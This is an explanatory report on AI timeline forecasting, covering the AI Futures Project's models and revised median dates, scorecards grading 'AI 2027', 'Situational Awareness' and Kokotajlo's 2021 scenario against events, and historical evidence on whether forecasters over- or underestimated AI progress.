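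titotal was right that the shape of the curve did most of the work. On the figures above, it halves the wait from 15 minutes, and nobody had evidence for 10% over 5% or 15%. This doesn't show that the resulting date was too early. It shows that the model gave readers little reason to believe the date beyond the forecasters' own judgement, and Lifland didn't fully believe it himself. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his was 2030, because he expected it to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

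### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which ties the time horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time. If investment slows or chips run short, effective compute grows more slowly and the model predicts later milestones, but it predicts earlier ones if AI speeds up research.

The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has three stages. The first ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, and its length depends on how quickly AIs improve at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. Whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends on whether AIs' research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The team runs the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.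 Only some of those inputs come from data, and the rest are what the paper calls "intuitive guesses".

The time-horizon threshold remained a weak point, so in August 2026 the team added two other ways to estimate when the AC would arrive. One uses coding uplift, and the other uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue is easy to measure, but forecasters still have to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. The threshold for uplift, which is hard to measure, is less arbitrary because a company would give up its programmers rather than its AI only if the AI were doing the great majority of the coding.

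A simplified uplift forecast in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) = 5 \times 4.25 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

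| Change | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32, the full model's median figure | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction for one unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4, from the same surveys | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound from a METR study | Spring 2030 |

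Raising the threshold by more than half moves the date back by less than four months. Uncertainty about present uplift spreads the date over more than two and a half years, even though researchers can in principle measure uplift today. METR thought its own figure was too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The survey figures are probably too high.

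Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three methods use the same forecast of effective compute and one person chose the inputs for each. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

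### How the medians moved

The December 2025 model pushed the team's dates back, and new evidence then brought them forward again. These are the median dates for an AC:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Faster doubling time; Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold |
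| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. With a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5, a wait of 40 months shrinks to 29. Brendan Halstead's first forecast, made in August, had a median of January 2029. All three used the same model and data, but their forecasts were still more than two years apart.

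In December, Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with his intuition that an AC couldn't be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Within eight months, his median date was about two years sooner.

The biggest departure from the model's forecasts came in November. METR's figures put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times its old level, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This implies that AI alone had raised the pace about 1.7-fold, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues found that even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. AI's contribution was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

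A forecaster who gets a result they considered that unlikely can blame the forecast or the measurement. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times more likely with the speed-up than without it to reach even odds. METR's evidence may not be that strong, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. But the 4% assumed that the model was right, and its authors had always said it might be wrong. They blamed the model, although their preliminary search for the fault was inconclusive.

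### Superintelligence in 2027?

All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work, at between 35% and 65% before 2028. They reached these figures after trying several extrapolations:

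| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AIs' research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in software research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift, extended exponentially | Mid 2028 |

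The February date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few runs that matched METR's figure, in a model that had just failed a test. In those runs, AIs typically already have the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date. The simpler methods don't depend on such unusual runs, and most still give dates in the second half of 2027 without assuming that automation speeds things up further. But several of them rely on data from one company, so their agreement can't rule out a mistake in that data.

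Cotra reached a similar conclusion by estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so doubling its overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour $L$ and their computing power for experiments $C$ matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$. With $C$ on its usual trend, a two- to three-fold speed-up then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more labour as researchers use up the easy ideas, so she guessed a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of 12 in informal polls. Her extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that better AI keeps raising that factor.

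The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputed both the size of the factor and what follows from it, though he had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. He noted that METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause, but not faster growth in computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In Cotra's formula, doubling $C$ halves the labour needed for the same speed-up. The extra computing matters for the extrapolation even if AI was the reason for buying it, because a company can't keep doubling its chips as quickly as it can copy software.

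He also found the reported uplift hard to believe. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. That figure understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already helping, and it comes from a different company. But it is far below 7 or 12, and people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would sacrifice than when responding with emoji on Slack, as Anthropic's staff did.

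His evidence from Google DeepMind is less convincing. He argues that if internal AI were driving progress as strongly as the reports suggest, Google could not have caught up in late 2026 with weaker internal models. But he concedes that Google's best unreleased models may still be behind, and a company can catch up for many other reasons, such as having more chips.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, took a position in between, putting the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thought many people were only now responding to evidence they should have accepted months earlier, and that some were overcorrecting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

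Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied AI research, and faster AI research need not carry over to other fields. This objection would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right. An AI can test a coding idea in minutes, but data on how to run a hospital or negotiate a contract may be slow to collect however clever the AI is. Lorica likewise noted that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

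The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave little time for such delays. Suppose someone gives a SAR an 80% chance of arriving in 2027 and a TED-AI a 65% chance, the top of the team's range. Since a TED-AI would also count as a SAR, they must believe that if a SAR arrives in 2027, there is about an 81% chance that AI will match top experts in virtually every other field by the end of that year. METR's report provides almost no evidence for that step, and the model's documentation calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

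## How well year-by-year scenarios have matched events

People check scenarios against events in two ways. Some split the scenario into separate claims and mark each one right or wrong. This works for almost any subject, including politics, but it treats an event that happens a month late the same as one that never happens. Others measure how far events have progressed through the scenario and compare that with the time that has passed. Forecasters can use this pace to correct the scenario's later dates, but the method works only for developments that can be expressed in numbers.

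### Marking *What 2026 looks like* claim by claim

In early 2025 a reader of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario went through its entries for 2022 to 2024, wrote down everything that could reasonably count as a prediction, and marked each one:

| Year described | Claims | Fully correct | Wrong | Partly correct or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

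The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. This fall would be expected if errors in each year of the story carried over into the next, although with so few claims some of it could be chance. Over the three years, 19 of 35 claims were fully correct and 7 were wrong, a good result for a story that Kokotajlo didn't expect to come true in detail.

The reader also rated how hard each claim had been to foresee, from 1 (already common knowledge) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Every wrong claim was rated 3 or higher, so Kokotajlo was wrong only on his riskier predictions.

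These marks are rough. The reader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Other people have judged some of the claims differently. The reader thought the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models was among the most impressive. When Collier went over the scenario with Kokotajlo in 2026, she treated it as a miss because companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. The reader thought the claim that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but someone else found it completely accurate. Changing the first mark would lower the 2024 result from 44% to 38%, while changing the second would raise it to 50%.

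Kokotajlo told Collier that his best predictions were about technology. He had written about AIs that make "notes to self" before answering, which developers now call chain of thought, and about "bureaucracies" of AIs that call on each other and review each other's work, now known as agent frameworks. He expected developers in 2025 to care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger, and he expected useful AI assistants in 2026. He was also about right that training runs would cost over $100 million in 2023 and that revenue could repay them within a year or so. He said he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he got lucky with the exact years.

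He did much worse on politics. He expected AI propaganda to grow enormously between 2024 and 2026, until liberals and conservatives in the West used entirely separate online services. Neither happened on anything like that scale. He says that technology companies in 2021 seemed to be using moderation to steer political debate, and he assumed they would do the same with AI. Instead, many of them stopped and some changed sides, reversing the political trend he had extended. He also wondered whether the propaganda exists but outsiders can't see it, though one could defend almost any prediction of hidden influence that way.

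He predicted too much change in some areas and too little in others. He expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. He put American restrictions on chip sales to China in 2024, two years after they began. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, when by his estimate the number was already in the billions.

### Scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

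*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Much of it extends trends in computing power, so it is less purely a scenario than Kokotajlo's stories, but it also describes a dated sequence of events that leads to superintelligence. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded its main predictions in the middle of 2026:

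| Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of the essay |
| Open-source models fade, which gives the United States a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
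| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and decisive military advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Three of the four graded predictions succeeded, but those three were mostly about the inputs to AI and its early results. The predictions about transformative AI itself have not been graded yet.

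The one "wrong" verdict depends on how the grader read the essay. The grader took Aschenbrenner to mean that open models would fade, but Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best American ones and much cheaper. On a narrower reading, he meant only that the very best models would stay private, and they had. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy advice, to treat trained models as state secrets, depends on it. When a reader objected that this wasn't a clear miss, the grader partly conceded. The grader had already said that the verdict would go back to "open" if the gap grew past about 18 months for two generations of models.

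An earlier evaluation, Harris's *How did Leo do* (2026), called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in March the most generous count was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad with three months still to go, and Harris softened the wording. The reader had a point, because if revenue grew fivefold a year, roughly what the AI Futures Project expected of the leading company, $60 billion would become $100 billion in about four months. The later scorecard counted only about $45 billion, for OpenAI and Anthropic together, which is about six months short at the same growth rate, but claim-by-claim grading records a miss in both cases.

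Harris had AI models do most of the analysis, and his first version gave little space to the arms race between the United States and China. Another reader pointed out that the essay's argument depends on that race more than on anything else, and saw no sign of one. Others thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but saw little evidence of a large national push. Harris then added a section on China. Because a scorecard gives each row the same space, it can look favourable even if it omits the most important prediction.

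### Lenient grading and easy claims

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged most of its own non-numerical claims for 2025 to be on pace. Some were easy to get right, such as a long passage in *AI 2027* about a company training its model to follow a written specification, which the project admits companies were already doing when it published the scenario. Others were graded generously. The project had predicted that coding AIs would take instructions through Slack or Teams, and it counted this as correct in spirit because the AIs had become more autonomous, even though not many people used them that way.

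They also recorded misses. For example, the leading company in the story is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they put the real lead at two months at most.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog were stricter. The authors had counted AI's ability to help make biological weapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the higher level, and that the underlying studies were mostly about helping novices. Another asked how so many claims about the fictional Agent-1 could be correct when the authors' graph seemed to give it a time horizon of between a week and a month, far longer than any real model had. A third had expected from the story that companies would keep their best models to themselves for months, but customers seemed to be getting them after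 about one month. One of the authors agreed that this was a miss and said he had forgotten to mention it.

A vague claim can also be judged correct on very different evidence. *AI 2027* put China's best company about six months behind in mid-2026. A copy of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from August calls this "basically right", citing a measured gap of four months and adding that the true gap was probably larger. The AI Futures Project later changed the four-month figure to seven and kept the verdict. Both figures are fairly close to six, but a claim that counts as right with either one doesn't test the scenario much.

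Outside graders aren't always tougher. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that events had essentially caught up with all the August 2025 predictions by the end of September, which put them only about a month behind the scenario. That is hard to reconcile with results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AIs fix real software faults. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 81%. Even if the verdict was right, events took five months to cover four months of the scenario. That is 0.8 times the predicted pace, and the delay would keep growing at that rate.

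Nobody can yet grade some of the most important claims. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that benchmarks and revenue can be scored strictly, but no equally strict test exists for whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard includes a similar caveat about its own grades. Concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so every scorecard focuses more on numbers than on strategic claims, which may matter more.

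### The scenarios people remember

Readers mostly hear about the scenarios that turned out well, which makes their writers look more skilled than they are. If twenty equally skilled people each wrote a scenario with 35 claims, and each claim had a 40% chance of being fully correct, they would get 14 right on average. The luckiest would typically get about 19, the number Kokotajlo got. Readers who remembered only that writer would expect another 19 next time, when the best guess is 14. Claims in a real scenario tend to succeed or fail together, which makes luck matter even more.

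How far this applies to Kokotajlo depends on how many comparable scenarios existed in 2021, which nobody has counted. If there were only three, the best would typically get 16 or 17 under the same assumptions, and his 19 would look more like skill. He has said that few people write such detailed stories. That makes luck a less likely explanation for his result, but it also leaves few competitors to compare him with.

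*AI 2027* is a better test because it was famous before anyone could know whether it was accurate, so it wasn't picked out for its results. But its reputation owed something to the earlier success, and Kokotajlo and colleagues list "previous forecasting successes" among what informed it. Its website invited people to write alternatives, and AI Futures Project's *About Us* page named several other scenarios. Without similar grades for those, there is no way to tell whether *AI 2027* is typical of scenarios or one of the best.

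### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project's preferred way to score its scenario has four steps. Write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and if so, measure how fast they are moving through it. The forecaster then stretches or shrinks the rest of the story to match:

$$\text{new date} = \text{start} + \frac{\text{scenario date} - \text{start}}{\text{pace}}$$

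*AI 2027* starts in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding around January 2027, 21 months later, and becomes superintelligent by December 2027, 32 months after the start. If events move at 65% of that speed, AI would take over coding after about 32 months, around December 2027, and become superintelligent after about 49 months, by about May 2029.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
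|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.5 | October 2028 | August 2030 |

When Kokotajlo published the scenario, his median date for the intelligence explosion was already a year later than the one in the story, as Astral Codex Ten explained at the time. A pace below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the authors were too optimistic about speed. Delaying the events of 2027 by a year implies a pace between 0.64 and 0.73, so his median would have been about right if the pace had stayed near 0.65.

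### February 2026: about 65%

The first full grading used data up to the end of 2025. These were its main results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
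| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI software research (uplift) | | | 0.17 |
| Computing power | | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run | |

The AI Futures Project summarised these as roughly 65%, from a range of 58% to 66%. It first grouped the predictions into categories so that computing power counted only once. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown nearly as fast as predicted, so they heavily influence a plain average.

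An invented example shows how much this matters. If the seven computing predictions scored 95% and the other eight averaged 57.5%, the average of all fifteen would be 75%. If computing power were instead one of five categories and the other four averaged 57.5%, the average would be 65%. The authors had a good reason to score by category, although it gave them the worse result. They were much less certain about what a given amount of computing power can do than about how much there would be.

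The time horizon has two results because the scenario's published graph contained a mistake. Real progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the scenario's April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A reader could reasonably call the forecast a miss based on the graph or a success based on the model, and the story itself doesn't settle which is right.

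Uplift did worst by far. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important measure, because the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that the 65% mostly reflected things with less bearing on real-world ability. In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that 17% was harsh. When he and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 because a later METR study found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. By their later estimates, uplift at the end of 2025 was only about what they had originally assumed for the start of the story.

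A hypothetical example shows how that gives such a low figure. Suppose a story has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in ten months, but in reality it rises from 1.03 to 1.23 over the same period. Uplift has grown as fast as predicted, but it has only reached the level the story gave for six weeks in, so the pace is six weeks divided by ten months, or 0.15. Lifland described the actual result as progress "17% slower", which would be a pace of 0.83, but Kokotajlo's explanation makes sense only if 0.17 is the pace itself.

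Kokotajlo is right that a late start differs from slow growth. A constant delay would shift the later dates by months, while a pace of 0.17 would push the automation of coding to the mid-2030s. The criticism in Second Thoughts is still valid, because the forecast misjudged where AI stood at the time of writing, and the error was in the quantity that drives the scenario's events in 2027.

### August 2026: 70% to 90%

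Six months later the range had risen to 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The AI Futures Project expected an Automated Coder in mid-2027 if the figure was 75%, and in early 2028 if it was 60%.

Part of the rise came from faster progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues had noted in April that AI coding agents improved more in three to five months than they had expected. Revenue moved further ahead of the scenario's prediction. Valuation had been at 44% of the predicted pace and was now about on schedule. OpenAI was valued at about $850 billion and Anthropic was reportedly raising money at $900 billion, compared with the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026. Valuations change mainly when a company raises money, so one funding round can make this measure jump.

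The authors also changed their method. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. They left out the computing budget of China's leading company because they had too little data. They also estimated uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally, instead of comparing one estimate with both predictions as before. These changes make it impossible to say how much of the rise was due to AI, although old predictions do become less informative with time.

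If both figures are taken at face value, progress sped up to about 87% of the story's pace between the end of December and the middle of August. In the first nine months, events moved at 65% of the story's pace and covered about six months of it. By the middle of August, after sixteen and a half months at an average of 75%, they had covered a little over twelve. That means they covered about six and a half months of the story in the last seven and a half. A multiplier measured from the start is slow to show this change because it still includes the slow months of 2025.

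### November 2026: five months ahead

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which would mean events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Events had taken nineteen months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in twenty-four, so they had moved at about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

This figure can't be compared with the earlier ones because it uses only AI's contribution to the speed of progress, while the February and August results averaged many measures. If it were the overall pace, the story's automation of coding would fall in August 2026. In that same month, Kokotajlo gave November 2027 as his median date for an Automated Coder.

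A related measure, research uplift, had scored worst in February. Together, the two results would mean that AI's contribution to research had advanced 22 months along the scenario's timeline in nine months. Some of that change was probably real, but the evidence also changed, from staff surveys and guesses to an analysis of capability scores at one company. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be 1.24 instead of 1.7. Mowshowitz asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

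*AI 2027* was too fast, not too slow, on time horizon. In February the authors said that a typical run of their original model, at the story's speed, reached an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's November result was about one working week, but at only 50% reliability. Even if the 80% horizon was also a week, it would not reach three weeks until about May 2027, nearly six months later, at the latest doubling time. If it was a quarter of the 50% horizon, it would reach three weeks about a year late. Their newer model, set to the same speed, gives a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, and events would be much further behind that. *AI 2027* was therefore five months too slow on one measure and at least four months too fast on another in the same month.

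Independent checks suggest that the scenario has been moderately accurate. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an analysis by MIT Technology Review, which found the scenario largely correct on revenue, power use, datacentre spending, coding and hacking. Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, had estimated until a few weeks before December that events were moving at about 70% of its pace. His estimate is close to the authors' own results, which suggests that they did not grade themselves much too generously. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario "feels roughly on track", with core capabilities ahead of schedule.

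### What one multiplier hides

MIT Technology Review also found that the scenario's social, economic and regulatory forecasts had missed badly. The AI Futures Project's largest error in August was on how much attention the public pays to AI, which it measured with a survey that showed no increase. The formula can't produce a usable date from that measure alone, since dividing by a pace of zero puts the date infinitely far away, but it can once the measure is averaged with others. If five measures have a pace of 90% and the survey measure has a pace of zero, the average is 75%, and the survey measure alone moves the forecast for automated coding from March to August 2027.

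One author thought the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. A reader replied that people who follow AI closely mostly meet others who do, so the survey deserved more trust than the author's impression. The author largely accepted this for anyone with no other evidence. He also passed on a suggestion to leave public attention out of a multiplier used for dating AI progress, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice it. The reader agreed, and the suggestion seems right, but the missed prediction still counts against the scenario as a description of the future world.

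Averaging the speeds of different measures can mislead even when the measures belong together. The authors' February estimate put company finances at 80% of the scenario's pace, the average of revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%. At those speeds, a year of the scenario's progress takes 10 months for revenue and 27 for valuation. The average is 19 months, which is a pace of 64%. Averaging the speeds therefore gives an earlier date than averaging the times, and if an event in the scenario requires both revenue and valuation to reach a given level, the slower one sets the date.

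A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic problem, that steady progress until early 2027 doesn't show that a sudden takeover of office work will follow. The multiplier extends the pace of 2025 and 2026 into a period when, in the story, AI does the research itself. The February post shows how much this assumption matters. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved its estimated takeoff dates from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, even though the 65% pace stayed the same.

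China is the clearest example of the limits of rescaling. In the mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. By August the authors saw no sign of this, although they still thought the scenario's estimate that China has 12% of the world's computing power for AI was reasonable. If China is simply behind schedule, a pace of 75% would delay the merger by a few months. But if its government has decided to treat AI as an ordinary industry, no multiplier can give the right date, and China would have much less reason to steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

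## Whether forecasters expect AI progress to be too fast or too slow

Whether forecasters have expected AI progress to be too fast or too slow depends on the subject and the forecaster. Since about 2021, most groups have underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability, especially in mathematics, and how much revenue the companies selling it would earn. Predictions of changes in politics, public opinion and employment have more often been too early. Leaders of AI companies have also more often been too early, and they are the main group to have overestimated what AI could do.

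### Early predictions that came due

The first people to forecast AI expected it far too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the cryptanalyst I. J. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. These cases come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists only forecasts it classes as wrong or still open, so they can't show how often early forecasters were right.

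In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered a wider collection of predictions and found that people tended to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead. Someone who always answers "20 years" gives too early a date until 20 years before human-level AI arrives, and too late a date after that. If it arrives in 2030, that answer was 40 years too early in 1970, exactly right in 2010 and ten years too late in 2020.

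*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that AI researchers still have this habit. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2061 in a 2016 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. If they had kept the date 45 years away, the 2023 answer would have been 2068, so something must have changed their forecast. But the new distance of 24 years is within the familiar range.

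### Milestones and benchmarks, 2016 to 2023

Researchers in the 2016 survey also gave dates for narrower milestones, which turned out about right. Levermore (2023) judged that they had expected 9 of the milestones by early 2023 and that 10 had happened. He calculated their Brier score as 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had put them closer by the same factor.

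Individuals could do about as well. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He was most accurate where he could extrapolate from numbers and less accurate where he relied on a few optimistic experts.

Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 69 questions about AI that it had commissioned on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019 and that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole leaned neither way. The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than the underestimates, because one of the computing measures was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in any six months depends on when conferences take place.

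Forecasters' errors on benchmarks became much larger in 2022. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley had commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, with prizes for accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, about what they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, they expected 57% and AI reached about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought plausible. AI also did slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos, and slightly worse at recognising pictures altered to fool it, a test of robustness.

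The forecasters had some excuses. The record MATH score of 50.3% came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so they would have looked much better with a deadline one day earlier. The website also limited how wide a range people could give. But Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who used software without that limit, and they still put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for *2026*.

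Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt entered his own for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. So forecasters were able to correct for the previous year's large miss, at least on the same two tests a year ahead.

### Superforecasters against experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared two kinds of forecaster on the same questions. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and *superforecasters*, generalists with an outstanding record on other subjects. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved:

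| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. The four results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. A well-calibrated person could give each a 25% chance and still see all four happen, but a forecast of 2.3% is harder to excuse.

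The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI because they expected more from new technology in general, not because they understood AI better. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times the true amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

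### A one-year test

A survey about 2025 drew a very different crowd. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience of working on or studying AI, and half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
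|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
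| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it used a best score of 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low. Some people who underestimated the Cybench score hadn't extended the existing trend, while others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

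The survey's timing strongly affected its FrontierMath result. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Without the later responses, the survey would have produced another large underestimate in mathematics.

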